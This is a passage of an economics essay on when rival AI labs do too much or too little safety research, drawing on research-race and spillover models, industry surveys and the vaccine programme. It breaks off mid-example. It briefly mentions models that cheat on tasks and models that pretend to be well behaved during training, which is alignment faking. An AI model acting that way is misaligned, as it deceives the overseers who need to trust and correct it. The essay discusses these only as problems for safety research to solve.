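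Firms that merge completely would do even more research than the cooperating rivals, because they would keep more of the gain, but they would also restrict sales. For leakage above 1/2, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin found that output comes closest to the ideal when firms cooperate on research and compete in the market. At low leakage, the advantage of cooperation disappears. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers: Erratum* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990), which corrected a reversed inequality, made clear that firms that compete in both research and sales then do the most research, though still less than the ideal.

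The threshold of 1/2 is specific to this model, which has two firms, one product and a straight-line demand curve. It arises because each firm's research takes sales from the other. If the firms sold in separate markets, the −1 would vanish and any leakage would make joint research larger than separate research. This suggests that two AI labs have most to gain from agreeing to do more research on problems that don't affect which of them wins customers. Preventing a rare disaster might be such a problem, but making a coding model more reliable probably isn't.

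In their correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected β to be higher for general, early-stage research than for the development of a specific product, which fits Nelson's and Arrow's view that firms underspend most on basic research. They also expected standardised products to leave more room for leakage than distinctive ones.

In a 1984 paper cited by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, John Hartwick found that Dasgupta and Stiglitz's conclusion about excessive duplication in research races no longer follows once firms benefit from each other's research.

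### How firms keep part of the value

Many companies do research without a patent, but few would if all their results leaked and rivals could copy them instantly. They must therefore have other ways to profit from research. In the early 1980s, economists at Yale and Columbia asked research managers what those ways were. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) analyses answers from 650 people in 130 lines of manufacturing business. The economists asked each manager to describe what was typical of the industry, so that nobody had to reveal a particular firm's practices.

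*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, reports a later survey of 1,478 American manufacturing research labs, run from Carnegie Mellon University in 1994. The Yale respondents rated each method's effectiveness from 1 to 7, while the Carnegie Mellon respondents estimated the percentage of their innovations for which each method had been effective.

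| Method | Yale: products (1–7) | Yale: processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon: products (%) | Carnegie Mellon: processes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents that prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35 | 23 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51 | 51 |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53 | 38 |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43 | 31 |
| Learning through production experience | 5.1 | 5.0 | not asked | not asked |
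| Complementary manufacturing | not asked | not asked | 46 | 43 |

Patents ranked below lead time and below sales and service in both surveys, for both products and production processes. Competitors can often design around a patent, and its owner may have difficulty proving in court that it is valid and that someone has infringed it. Patents worked unusually well in the drug industry, which is economists' standard example of a research race, so the winner in that example can keep much more of the gains than usual.

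Lead time protects the first firm because an imitator needs months or years to catch up, and by then the first firm may have regular customers and lower costs. Sales, service and manufacturing are complementary assets, which a firm needs to earn money from an invention and which a copier may lack. A rival can copy a better engine design more easily than it can build a network of repair shops.

Managers in the Yale survey rated secrecy the least effective way to protect products, but it ranked near the top in the later survey. Some of that rise may come from differences in how the questions were worded. The Yale managers also thought secrecy more useful for processes than for products, presumably because a customer can take a product apart but rarely sees the factory. A training method is more like a process, since users see only the finished model. By analogy, labs may find safety methods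 easier to hide than the economics of public goods suggests.

Both surveys rely on managers' opinions, which varied considerably within industries. Levin and colleagues also noted that their sample underrepresented small start-ups because it excluded firms without publicly traded securities.

A high capture share does not always benefit society. Levin and colleagues warned that a larger prize might simply attract more duplicative effort, the problem Loury had modeled. In a field where each advance builds on the last, strong protection can also stop competitors from making the next improvement. Levin and colleagues thought rapid progress in semiconductors in the 1950s and 1960s might have been impossible if the original inventors could have kept others out.

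### The cost of learning from a rival

Spence's firms receive a fraction of their rivals' knowledge without doing anything. In practice, a team that has never worked on a problem may not be able to use a solution even when somebody publishes it. Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called the ability to do so absorptive capacity, and argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that firms build it mainly through their own research. They changed the formula for a firm's knowledge to

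z = m + α × (β × the other firms' research + T)

Here T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities, and α is the fraction of the available knowledge that the firm can absorb. α rises with the firm's own research m. A firm that does no research has an α of zero, so it learns nothing from others, however much its rivals publish.

This can reverse the usual conclusion. Suppose, for example, that α = m / (m + 10), with amounts in millions of dollars, and that $40 million of useful outside knowledge is available. A firm that spends $10 million can absorb half of it, so its total is 10 + 20 = 30. Spending another $1 million adds about 1.95 to the total, with 1 coming from the firm's own research and about 0.95 from outside knowledge that it could not use before. If no outside knowledge were available, the extra $1 million would add only 1.

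Leakage gives a firm less reason to do research because its results help competitors, but also more reason because doing research lets it use competitors' results. Cohen and Levinthal showed that the second effect can be larger, especially when outside knowledge is hard to absorb. They tested the idea by combining the Yale survey with American government data on companies' research spending. In general, spending rose more with the relevance of the basic sciences than with the relevance of the applied sciences. They had expected this because basic findings are less tailored to a firm's needs and take more work to use.

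The Yale answers support this more directly. When Levin and colleagues asked how firms learn about competitors' technology, managers rated independent research the most effective way, ahead of licensing, reading publications and taking products apart. Copying was also expensive. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitation cost about 65% as much, on average, as the original innovation.

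Absorptive capacity may also help explain why drug companies in Cockburn and Henderson's data became more productive when their rivals did, because a firm with its own research programme could recognise and use a competitor's important result.

AI labs need to do some seemingly duplicative research to be able to use each other's work. If one lab publishes its anti-cheating method, a lab whose own team has spent months on the problem might have it running in a few weeks. A lab with no such team could need much longer, or could adopt the method without noticing that its own models cheat in a way the method doesn't catch. But this justifies a second team only up to a point. In a team of twelve, two researchers who reproduce published experiments might be enough to keep the lab able to learn from others, and the ten who are trying to reach the same remedy first would need some other justification.

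## How to tell whether a problem gets too much or too little research

Too many teams enter a research race when part of what the winner gains is taken from rivals (business stealing), but leakage, where others get part of the result's value, discourages teams from entering. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the value the winner keeps and how soon the other teams would have found the result anyway.

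### A test that combines the two failures

Suppose n equally good teams, each with a discovery rate of h, enter Loury's race for a result worth V to the world. The winner now keeps only a share s of that value, and the others still get nothing. With a discount rate of r, the last team to join expects a prize of

private gain = sVh / (r + nh)

The world gains from the last team only because the result arrives sooner. With n teams, the result is worth nhV / (r + nh) today. With one team fewer, it is worth (n − 1)hV / (r + (n − 1)h). The difference between the two is

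social contribution = Vrh / [(r + nh)(r + (n − 1)h)]

Dividing the private gain by the social contribution leaves s(r + (n − 1)h) / r, so the private gain is the larger of the two when

s > r / (r + (n − 1)h)

Above this threshold, a team that only just breaks even adds less to the world than it costs, so too many teams are working on the problem. Below it, some teams that would have been worth their cost stay out. The formula is an illustration that follows from the race model, not a measured fact about AI labs.

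The example in the table is a problem that would take one team four years on average to solve (h = 0.25), with r at 5%. The result is worth $1 billion, and the winner keeps 10% of that. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Teams | Expected wait (months) | Last team's private gain | Last team's social contribution | Threshold for s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 83.3 | 833.3 | 100% |
| 2 | 24 | 45.5 | 75.8 | 17% |
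| 3 | 16 | 31.3 | 28.4 | 9% |
| 4 | 12 | 23.8 | 14.9 | 6% |
| 5 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 5% |
| 6 | 8 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 4% |

The first team to work on a problem never makes the research excessive, because it can't keep more than the result's whole value. The third team brings the result forward by eight months, which at a discount rate of 5% a year adds a little under 3% of the result's value. But if the winner keeps 10% of that value, a one-in-three chance of winning gives the third team an expected gain of slightly more than 3%. The team gains more by joining than its work adds, so even a small capture share can attract too many teams.

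The number of teams that join also depends on what each one costs. If the winner's share is 10% and a team costs $20 million, four join, because a fifth would expect only $19.2 million. Three would be best, since the fourth adds only $14.9 million. With the same share and a cost of $60 million, only one team joins, although a second would add $75.8 million. At $100 million no team joins, even though the first would add $833 million.

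Changing the share the winner keeps, while holding the cost at $20 million, can also lead to too few teams, the best number, or too many. If the winner keeps 2%, no team can expect to recover its cost, so none joins. At 7%, three teams join, which is the best number. Nine join at 20%, and 49 would join if the winner could keep everything.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The losers of a race between AI labs would rarely get nothing, because they can use whatever the winner publishes. Suppose each of them gets a share ℓ of the value by copying, whether or not it had a team of its own. A lab then has less to gain from joining, because it would have received something anyway, and the threshold rises to

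[r + ℓ(n − 1)h] / [r + (n − 1)h]

With three teams and ℓ = 5%, the threshold is 14% instead of 9%. At $20 million a team, two teams now join instead of four, and the best number is three. The change is smaller if a lab needs its own researchers to understand what others publish, as Cohen and Levinthal argued, because staying out of the race is then less attractive.

*Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) models two firms that choose how hard to work and pay for their research as they go. When the winner receives a prize of 0.23, in the model's units, and the loser receives nothing, each firm chooses a discovery rate of 0.167 a year, about twice the 0.085 that would maximise their combined payoff. When the loser can copy the result at once and for free, so that both firms receive 0.23, each chooses 0.073, although 0.129 would be best for the pair. The expected wait for a discovery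 is three years in the first case and nearly seven in the second.

In this model, whether firms do too much or too little research depends on whether a firm would rather lose now or stay in the race. If losing is worse, each firm's effort harms the other and both do too much. If losing is better, because the loser can copy something valuable, each firm waits for the other to do the work and both do too little. Perfect protection for the winner always leads to too much research, and free, instant copying always leads to too little. Between these extremes, the result depends on the model's parameter values.

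Teams also differ in ability. If the other teams have a combined discovery rate of a, the threshold for a newcomer is r / (r + a), whatever the newcomer's own rate. With two existing teams at rates of 0.25 each, the threshold is 9% for both a brilliant newcomer and a mediocre one, although the brilliant one adds more for its cost. If the existing teams have rates of only 0.05 each, the threshold is 33%. A problem with one very capable team may therefore have less room for another team than a problem with four weak teams.

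A lab can usually add or remove a few researchers as well as start or close a whole team. If labs pay for research at the start, the same threshold applies to the last dollar of a team's budget as to the last team. If they pay as they go, the threshold is higher, because finishing earlier saves every team's running costs and each lab counts only its own. In Doraszelski's two-firm example, the total value is 0.23. If the loser gets nothing, both firms choose the best level of effort when the winner gets 0.112, or 49% of the value. The simple formula would give 37% at those discovery rates. Giving the winner 0.158 and the loser 0.073 leads to the same effort, so a planner can choose how unequal to make the rewards.

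The discount rate matters at least as much as any of this. A deadline, such as the launch of the system a safety method is meant for, also raises the threshold.

### Estimates for whole economies

Applying the test to one problem requires knowing the winner's share and the rivals' chances of success, and companies seldom publish either. Economists have instead estimated the overall balance for whole economies or large samples of firms.

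One approach relates an industry's productivity growth to the share of its income that it spends on research. Studies of this kind had found large returns, treating research as an ordinary investment, like buying machines. Jones and Williams (1998), in *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, showed that these estimates were more likely to be too low than too high, even though the studies ignored the possibility that researchers duplicate one another or use up the easy ideas, which would lower the return.

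They asked what would happen if society moved one unit of output from consumption to research this year, then cut research next year by just enough to put the stock of knowledge back on its old path. The extra consumption next year is the social return. In their model, new ideas depend on research effort raised to the power λ. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the ideas. With λ = 0.5, it yields only 41% more, because of congestion. The true return is then

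social return = regression estimate + (1 − λ) × growth rate of the economy

The regressions account for the cost of duplication, because an industry whose firms repeat each other's work has less productivity growth for the same spending. They leave out a small gain from having ideas early. When there is congestion and research keeps growing, ideas become more expensive to produce, so having one now saves a larger expense later. The correction for this gain can't exceed the economy's growth rate, which is a few percentage points.

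The 1997 working paper of the same title lists six earlier studies. Returns within the industry that did the research ranged from 17% to 34% a year. In the three studies that also counted benefits to industries buying its products, the total was 71% to 107%. Jones and Williams divided a cautious figure of about 28% by the 7% a year that investors had earned on shares over the previous century, and concluded that the best level of research spending was at least four times the actual level. The published version lowered this to at least two to four times.

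These figures cover applied research by profit-seeking companies, and Jones and Williams excluded basic science. They also assumed that the regressions leave out nothing important. If some industries had better opportunities, and so spent more on research and grew faster, the estimates would be too high. Getting from a measured return to a fourfold increase in spending also depends on the model's equations holding well outside the range of the data.

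Jones and Williams's later paper, *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), took the opposite route and built four of the distortions into a model of the economy. Duplication and creative destruction, in which a new product takes profits from an old one, lead firms to do too much research. Incomplete capture leads them to do too little. Knowledge spillovers to later researchers have the same effect, unless the easy ideas run out so quickly that each discovery makes the next one harder. With realistic values, the modeled economy typically did too little research. The exceptions were cases with heavy duplication.

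### Separating leakage from business stealing

An economy-wide estimate combines the benefit that a firm's research gives to other firms with the business that it takes from them. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how closely firms match in the fields where they patent and in the industries where they sell. A firm should mostly benefit from research by a company with similar technology and different customers, and mostly be hurt by research by a company with different technology and the same customers.

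"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" found that firms' research helped other firms more than it harmed them, and that society's return on research was at least twice the firm's own. Small firms' research benefited others less, because these firms tended to work in technological niches where few could use their results.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the original study with data up to 2015 and 1,985 American companies instead of 705. A company's market value was about 3% higher when firms with similar technology had done 10% more research, and a little under 1% lower when its competitors had done 10% more. From these and similar results, they estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 58 cents a year to society and 14 cents to the firm that spends it. Both returns were broadly stable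 over thirty years.

Breaking down these two figures shows both failures. Of the firm's 14 cents, only about 3.5 come from making the firm more productive, and the other 10 are sales it takes from competitors. Of society's 58 cents, about 54 go to other firms with related technology. Business stealing therefore accounts for most of a typical firm's incentive to do research, but the firm still does far too little, because the benefit to other firms is much larger than the sales it takes.

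The numbers depend on the strong assumptions that every firm has the same size and the same links to others, and that half of any fall in a competitor's market value reflects lost sales and half reflects lower prices. Shared good fortune could also make firms in one technology appear to help each other. To check for this, Lucking and colleagues used changes in tax credits, which alter a firm's research spending for reasons unrelated to its prospects. The effect on productivity held up, but the benefit to market value fell by two-thirds. The sample also contains only listed companies with patents, most of them manufacturers. Data like these would not capture leakage from a lab that publishes a safety method without patenting it.

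The balance also varies between industries. Among the high-technology sectors that Bloom and colleagues compared, competitors' research did the most harm in pharmaceuticals. Lucking and colleagues suggest this is because the industry has many similar drugs. This seems to conflict with Cockburn and Henderson's finding that drug companies became more productive when their rivals did, but both can be true if a competitor's discovery makes a firm's own research easier while taking away some of its customers. In their updated study, Lucking and colleagues also found that firms spent more on research when their competitors did, at least after 1995, whereas Cockburn and Henderson had found almost no such link in earlier drug-industry data.

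### The return on everything at once

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the benefit of research as a whole without tracing who benefits from whose work. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of Jones and Williams.) They imagined that the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed the same projects. Every later advance would arrive a year late, so income would be about 1.8% lower from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss equals 36% of one year's income. The country would have saved only the 2.7% of income it spends on research. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of $13.30 for each dollar spent.

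Since the calculation includes all spending and all growth, it already counts failed and duplicated projects. Its main weakness is the assumption that research causes all of the growth. Jones and Summers therefore tried less generous versions. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, a dollar of research returns $4.90. If new ideas are useful only with new equipment, and the cost of all that equipment is included, the return is $4. They had difficulty finding a plausible case with a lower return, and counting longer lives or benefits abroad raises it.

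All of these are averages, which can be high even when additional research adds little, just as the average catch can be good on a fishing ground too crowded for another boat. Jones and Summers estimated the return on additional research separately, using a model of economic growth. In their most congested case, doubling research effort produces only 17% more innovation, yet an extra dollar still earns 16% a year. The return stays high because they required the model to match observed growth. If extra effort achieves so little today, the model can match that growth only if past discoveries contribute a great deal to new ones, which makes each further discovery more valuable. They did not examine which kinds of research have the highest returns.

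### Shortage and crowding at the same time

Some problems can be severely crowded even when there is too little research overall. Suppose there are eleven problems, each with a solution worth $1 billion, and the same discovery rate and $20 million cost per team as before. The best number of teams is three per problem, or 33 in total. The winner can keep 30% of the value of solving one problem, perhaps because the solution makes a coding model noticeably better, but only 1% for each of the others.

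Fourteen teams join the race on the profitable problem, and nobody works on the other ten. Total research is less than half of what it should be, yet the profitable problem has eleven teams too many. Those eleven cost $220 million and add only $48 million in value. An economist who looked only at the totals would see $280 million of research producing a result worth $986 million. That return of about $3.50 per dollar is close to the cautious estimates for the whole economy, so the economist would have no reason to suspect that most of the money was wasted.

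Crowding can occur even when all problems are equally attractive, because firms keep their plans secret. In *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, Gabrovski (2017) modelled firms that each pick an idea without knowing the others' choices. If 100 firms choose at random among 100 ideas, about 37 ideas attract no firms and about 26 attract two or more. With 200 firms, about 14 ideas are still untouched, and more than half of the firms' work is duplication.

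When Gabrovski fitted the model to economic data, 39% of innovation was wasteful duplication, and growth was only two-thirds of what firms could have achieved by coordinating. Coordination would have been worth 13% of consumption, with about 10 points coming from taking up neglected ideas and less than 3 from avoiding repeated work. The model also supports taxing research spending, the opposite of what Jones and Williams's results suggest, because the harm from crowding in the model outweighs the benefit of discoveries to later researchers. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the model assumes that firms choose at random among equally valuable ideas, which real firms don't do.

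Evidence of a general shortage of AI safety research seems to be a weak reason to support whatever labs are already doing. In the example with eleven problems, a subsidy that paid half of every team's cost would raise the number of teams on the crowded problem from 14 to 29 but leave the other ten problems with none. Even after the subsidy, a team on one of those ten would cost a lab $10 million, and the lab would expect to earn only $8.3 million from it.

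## When parallel attempts are worth their cost

The extra teams in the example with eleven problems could only save time, because the race model assumes that every team will succeed if it keeps going. In practice, some approaches never work, so a problem might go unsolved without an extra team.

### Testing several designs before choosing one

Richard Nelson, who had explained why firms spend too little on basic research, warned in a 1961 article against condemning independent, competing efforts as wasteful. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retraces his main example. An air force wants a new fighter but can't tell from the drawings which design is good, so it builds prototypes. Each costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case finishing the design takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and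 50 months. The air force finishes only one design, and it picks a good one if any prototype proves good.

The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month the work takes, which is the cost of delay Nelson assumed. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
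| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

A second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later development, because the air force is less likely to end up with a bad design. Building two prototypes is therefore cheaper than building one, and it is also faster. A third raises the total cost by $2.8 million and saves a little over four months, so it is worth building if finishing a month sooner is worth more than about $650,000.

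Nelson (1959) argues in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND memorandum, that the case for parallel projects is clearest when the advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. By analogy, an AI lab could use a small model to test several remedies for cheating before choosing one for a large model. This would work only if results on the small model predict results on the large one.

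Scherer objected that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. With a limit of three prototypes, this lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. It is better than building several at the same time only if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Working in sequence is more attractive when each attempt teaches something that helps the next, but less so when parallel teams can learn from one another.

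In 1942, with little time to try methods one at a time, American officials backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but officials cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later.

An air force can stop at three prototypes, but rival teams each decide for themselves whether to join. Pankaj Tandon's *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (1983) models research as random sampling and finds both overinvestment and useful duplication. To see how both can occur, suppose each team's method is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $100 million, and everyone uses the best one. The best method is worth $50 million on average with one team, $66.7 million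 with two and $75 million with three. If each team costs $12 million, a second is worth adding but a third is not. But if the winner keeps the full value of its method, seven teams will join, because each can still expect $12.5 million on average, before costs. The net benefit falls from about $43 million with two teams to $3.5 million with seven.

### The same goal by different methods

Suppose any one team has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If the teams use unrelated approaches, the chance that they all fail is 0.7 raised to the power of the number of teams. The second column of the table gives the chance that at least one succeeds. In the third column, all the teams use the same approach, which has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each team has a 60% chance of getting it to work, so one team alone still has a 30% chance of success.

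| Teams | Unrelated approaches | Same approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |

With a shared approach, the chance of success can never exceed 50%. If the approach is unsound, extra teams add nothing.

The three anti-cheating teams share a goal, but they duplicate one another's method only if they all rely on a second model. Counting the teams on each problem doesn't show whether they use the same method.

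The difference greatly affects how many teams are too many. If the successful teams split the reward equally, the third of three teams with unrelated approaches can expect 22% of the reward and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success. The problem is therefore crowded only if the successful teams keep more than about 67% of the result's value. In the earlier race, the threshold for three teams was 9%.

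But rivals may have too little reason to choose different methods. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), Dasgupta and Maskin modelled two firms that each choose a project. The more similar their projects, the more likely the firms are to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more than conventional ones. Society uses only the better of the two results, and the firm that produced it gets the whole reward. They proved that such firms choose projects that are too similar.

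For example, suppose one team is using an approach with a 30% chance of success. A second team can copy the approach, in which case both succeed or both fail, or it can try an unrelated approach with a 15% chance. If it copies, it has a 30% chance of getting half the reward, so it expects 15% of the reward on average. If it tries the other approach, it expects 12.75%, because it would sometimes have to share. So it copies, and the chance that at least one team finds a solution stays at 30% instead of rising to 40.5%. Most of the benefit of trying the other approach would have gone to the first team, which would no longer have had to share every success.

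If the unrelated approach had a 20% chance, the second team would choose it without encouragement. The bias therefore mainly affects approaches that look less promising than the favourite but are still worth trying.

Dasgupta and Maskin called their conclusion tentative. They also pointed out that simultaneous discoveries don't prove that researchers choose projects that are too similar, since even a well-chosen set will sometimes produce the same success twice. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) presents a later model in which a merger between firms reduces both duplication and the variety of projects, while stronger competition increases variety. If this applies to AI labs, having fewer of them would save some repeated work but leave more approaches untried.

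Popular safety methods may be too similar. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that only pretends to be well behaved during training. Three cheap techniques train a model on people's ratings, on another model's ratings, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. Five of the conditions could defeat all three. By contrast, debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters patterns inside a model, share only one clear threat, which is that training for good behaviour may generalise dangerously to new situations.

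Dung and Mai consider safeguards that a developer uses together. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together. Their comparison of techniques, which they describe as exploratory, rests on their judgement and not on experiments. Still, it resembles Dasgupta and Maskin's model in that the techniques that avoid the common weaknesses tend to be the expensive ones.

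### When a result has a deadline

A safety method may be useful only if it arrives before a lab trains or releases a particular generation of models. Suppose the chance to use it closes at a rate of d a year, so that with d = 0.5 it stays open for two years on average. The chance that it is still open after t years is e^(−dt), and a result that arrives then is worth V·e^(−(r+d)t) today. In the test of the winner's capture share, r + d therefore takes the place of r:

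s > (r + d) / (r + d + (n − 1)h)

With three teams, h = 0.25 and r = 0.05, setting d to 0.5 raises the threshold from 9% to about 52%. The next table uses the earlier example of a result worth $1 billion, of which the winner keeps 10%. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Teams | Chance of a result in time | Last team's private gain | Last team's social contribution | Threshold for s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
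| 1 | 33% | 31.3 | 312.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 23.8 | 163.7 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 19.2 | 100.7 | 52% |
| 4 | 67% | 16.1 | 68.2 | 42% |
| 8 | 80% | 9.8 | 23.4 | 24% |

At a cost of $20 million per team, four teams join without a deadline, although three would be best. With the deadline, only two join, although eight would be best. The deadline makes every team's work except the first's more valuable to the world, but it makes joining less profitable because the prize may vanish before anyone wins it. RAND drew the same practical lesson from Nelson's memorandum, that it is better to run more projects in parallel and spend faster on each if time is important.

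The result doesn't depend much on the closing date being random. If the chance to use the method ends after exactly two years, with no discounting before then, the threshold for three teams is about 56%.

Three teams may be too few for a safety result that labs need before the next generation of AI systems, even though three would be too many for a result that keeps its value for decades. This is an inference from the model, and any value of d for a real safety problem is a guess. It also depends on the teams having independent chances of success, since eight teams using the same unsound method would all miss the deadline.

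A lab that controls the release date can also wait. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.25, one team has a 50% chance of finishing in time, the same as two teams under the tighter deadline. Waiting has its own drawbacks, but it doesn't require more researchers.

### Covid-19 vaccines

In May 2020, the American government started Operation Warp Speed, which deliberately paid for several vaccines at once. Its planners wanted two candidates on each of four platforms, or ways of provoking an immune response. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the US government's auditors, reports that the programme publicly backed six candidates on three platforms:

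| Platform | Candidates | Used in a licensed vaccine before? |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Moderna, Pfizer/BioNTech | No |
| Harmless carrier virus | Janssen, AstraZeneca | No |
| Purified viral protein | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Yes |

By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, and regulators had authorised both messenger RNA vaccines, each about 95% effective in trials. By August 2021, GAO counted three authorised vaccines, but neither of the two protein vaccines was among them. A programme that backed only protein vaccines, the proven platform, would have had nothing to distribute by then, unless the extra money and attention had greatly sped up those two candidates.

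In *On Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (2021), General Gustave Perna testified to the US Senate that diversification protected against failures of safety, effectiveness, manufacturing or scheduling. The government also paid companies to start large-scale production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, which allowed doses to ship within 24 hours of authorisation. By February 2021, the federal vaccine operation had awarded contracts worth more than $31 billion. Some of the money depended on success. The government agreed to pay Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses once the company had a working vaccine, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*.

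The six candidates were only partly independent. They did not all use the same platform, which protected against one platform failing. But they all taught the immune system to recognise the same spike protein on the virus, so all six could have failed if that had been the wrong target.

The programme also wanted several vaccines to succeed for a reason that doesn't apply to most safety research. Each company could make only so many doses, so a second working vaccine meant that more people could get one sooner. Any number of labs can use the same safety method, so one success can serve them all. The vaccine case is therefore a stronger argument for starting several approaches than for continuing all of them after one has worked.

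### Repeating a result to check it

Dasgupta and Maskin claim that a second discovery adds no value, but they explicitly exclude independent confirmation from this claim. A team that repeats a result may find nothing new but still give others better reason to rely on that result.

Sparse autoencoders show why this matters in safety research. Several teams developed these tools, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, such as one that responds to percentage signs. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check that the model would never lie. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether the list would be the same each time. They trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They matched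 each feature in one run with its closest counterpart in the other.

In Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. In a much smaller model, 42% did, and even across nine runs on that model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. For example, one run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the nearest feature in the other run was unrelated. An older type of autoencoder was more stable. Earlier studies of that type had found more than 90% of features in both runs, though with smaller autoencoders.

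A single run could therefore lead a team to mistake a chance effect of the starting values for a fact about the model, or to miss a feature that matters for safety. A second run using the same method reduces both risks, but it has to vary whatever might have caused the error. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in the collection that group used had started from the same seed, so the match probably depended on the shared seed.

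The value of a check depends on how much it would change a decision. Suppose a lab thinks a published safety method has a 60% chance of working as described. An independent team would confirm a working method 90% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. A confirmation raises the lab's confidence to 87%, and a failure to confirm lowers it to 16%. If the lab is about to rely on the method for a powerful model, the check could be worth far more than the second team costs. The lab can rerun the experiment with a new random seed itself, but it may need outsiders to catch an error in its code or data.

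## Why rivals crowd into the same topics and rush their results

Competition affects how many researchers take part, which problems they choose, and how carefully they work. It may lead them to crowd into the best problems and to check their results least on the most important ones.

### Too many researchers on the best problems

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models a fixed number of researchers who divide themselves among many open problems. Whoever solves a problem first keeps the full value of the solution, so nobody avoids a problem because others would get some of the benefits. Researchers in the model still crowd into the most rewarding problems.

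Their simplest example has two problems and two periods. If we put it in dollars and years, one problem is worth $300 million and the other $100 million. One team working alone on a problem has a 37.5% chance of solving it in a year. If two teams work on the same problem, each has a 25% chance of solving it first, for a combined 50%. If both choose the larger problem, each expects $75 million in the first year. A team that switched to the smaller one would expect only $37.5 million, so both stay. In the second year, both teams work on the most valuable problem still open. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

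| First-year choice | Expected value, year 1 | Expected value, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams on the larger problem | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| One team on each problem | 150 | 105.5 | 255.5 |

The choices are equally good in the first year, but splitting up leaves better problems for the second year. A planner would count the value of a good problem that is still open, because somebody can solve it later. A competing team mostly ignores this value because it would have to share it with rivals, and its expected share shrinks as the number of rivals grows.

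Crowding also wastes effort when researchers change problems. If ten teams are working on a problem and one solves it, the other nine must spend effort getting started on something else.

The loss in the example is only about 2%. Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated that in a version of the example with many problems and researchers who can't move between them, the best allocation could produce up to about 20% more value than competition does. They found that the losses could be far larger when researchers do move.

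In the version without movement, the number of researchers competition draws to a problem rises roughly in proportion to the problem's value, but the best number rises roughly with the square root of its value. A problem worth nine times as much as another therefore attracts about nine times as many researchers, when about three times as many would be best. These approximations assume that researchers make discoveries independently and that both problems are worth much more than the least valuable one anyone works on.

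Easy problems, like valuable ones, attract crowds because they offer a high expected return on a researcher's time. Stronger patents wouldn't reduce this crowding, since they reward a firm after it solves a problem. The crowding occurs because nobody owns the problem beforehand, just as nobody owns the fish in the ocean.

### Quick results instead of valuable ones

Hopenhayn and Squintani's result depends on congestion, meaning that a second team on a problem adds less than the first. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) showed that competition can also misdirect research by making firms race toward easy but less valuable projects. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani, teams in Bryan and Lemus's model don't duplicate one another and can switch projects without penalty.

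A made-up example, simpler than Bryan and Lemus's model, shows how a race can favour the easy project. Two teams want to stop models from cheating. Each can build a quick patch, which is worth $70 million and has a discovery rate of 1 a year. Or it can look for a thorough fix, which has a discovery rate of only 0.25 but is worth $100 million because other researchers can build on it. The first team to finish either one gets its full value, and the race ends. With a discount rate of 5%, a team's expected payoffs in millions of dollars are:

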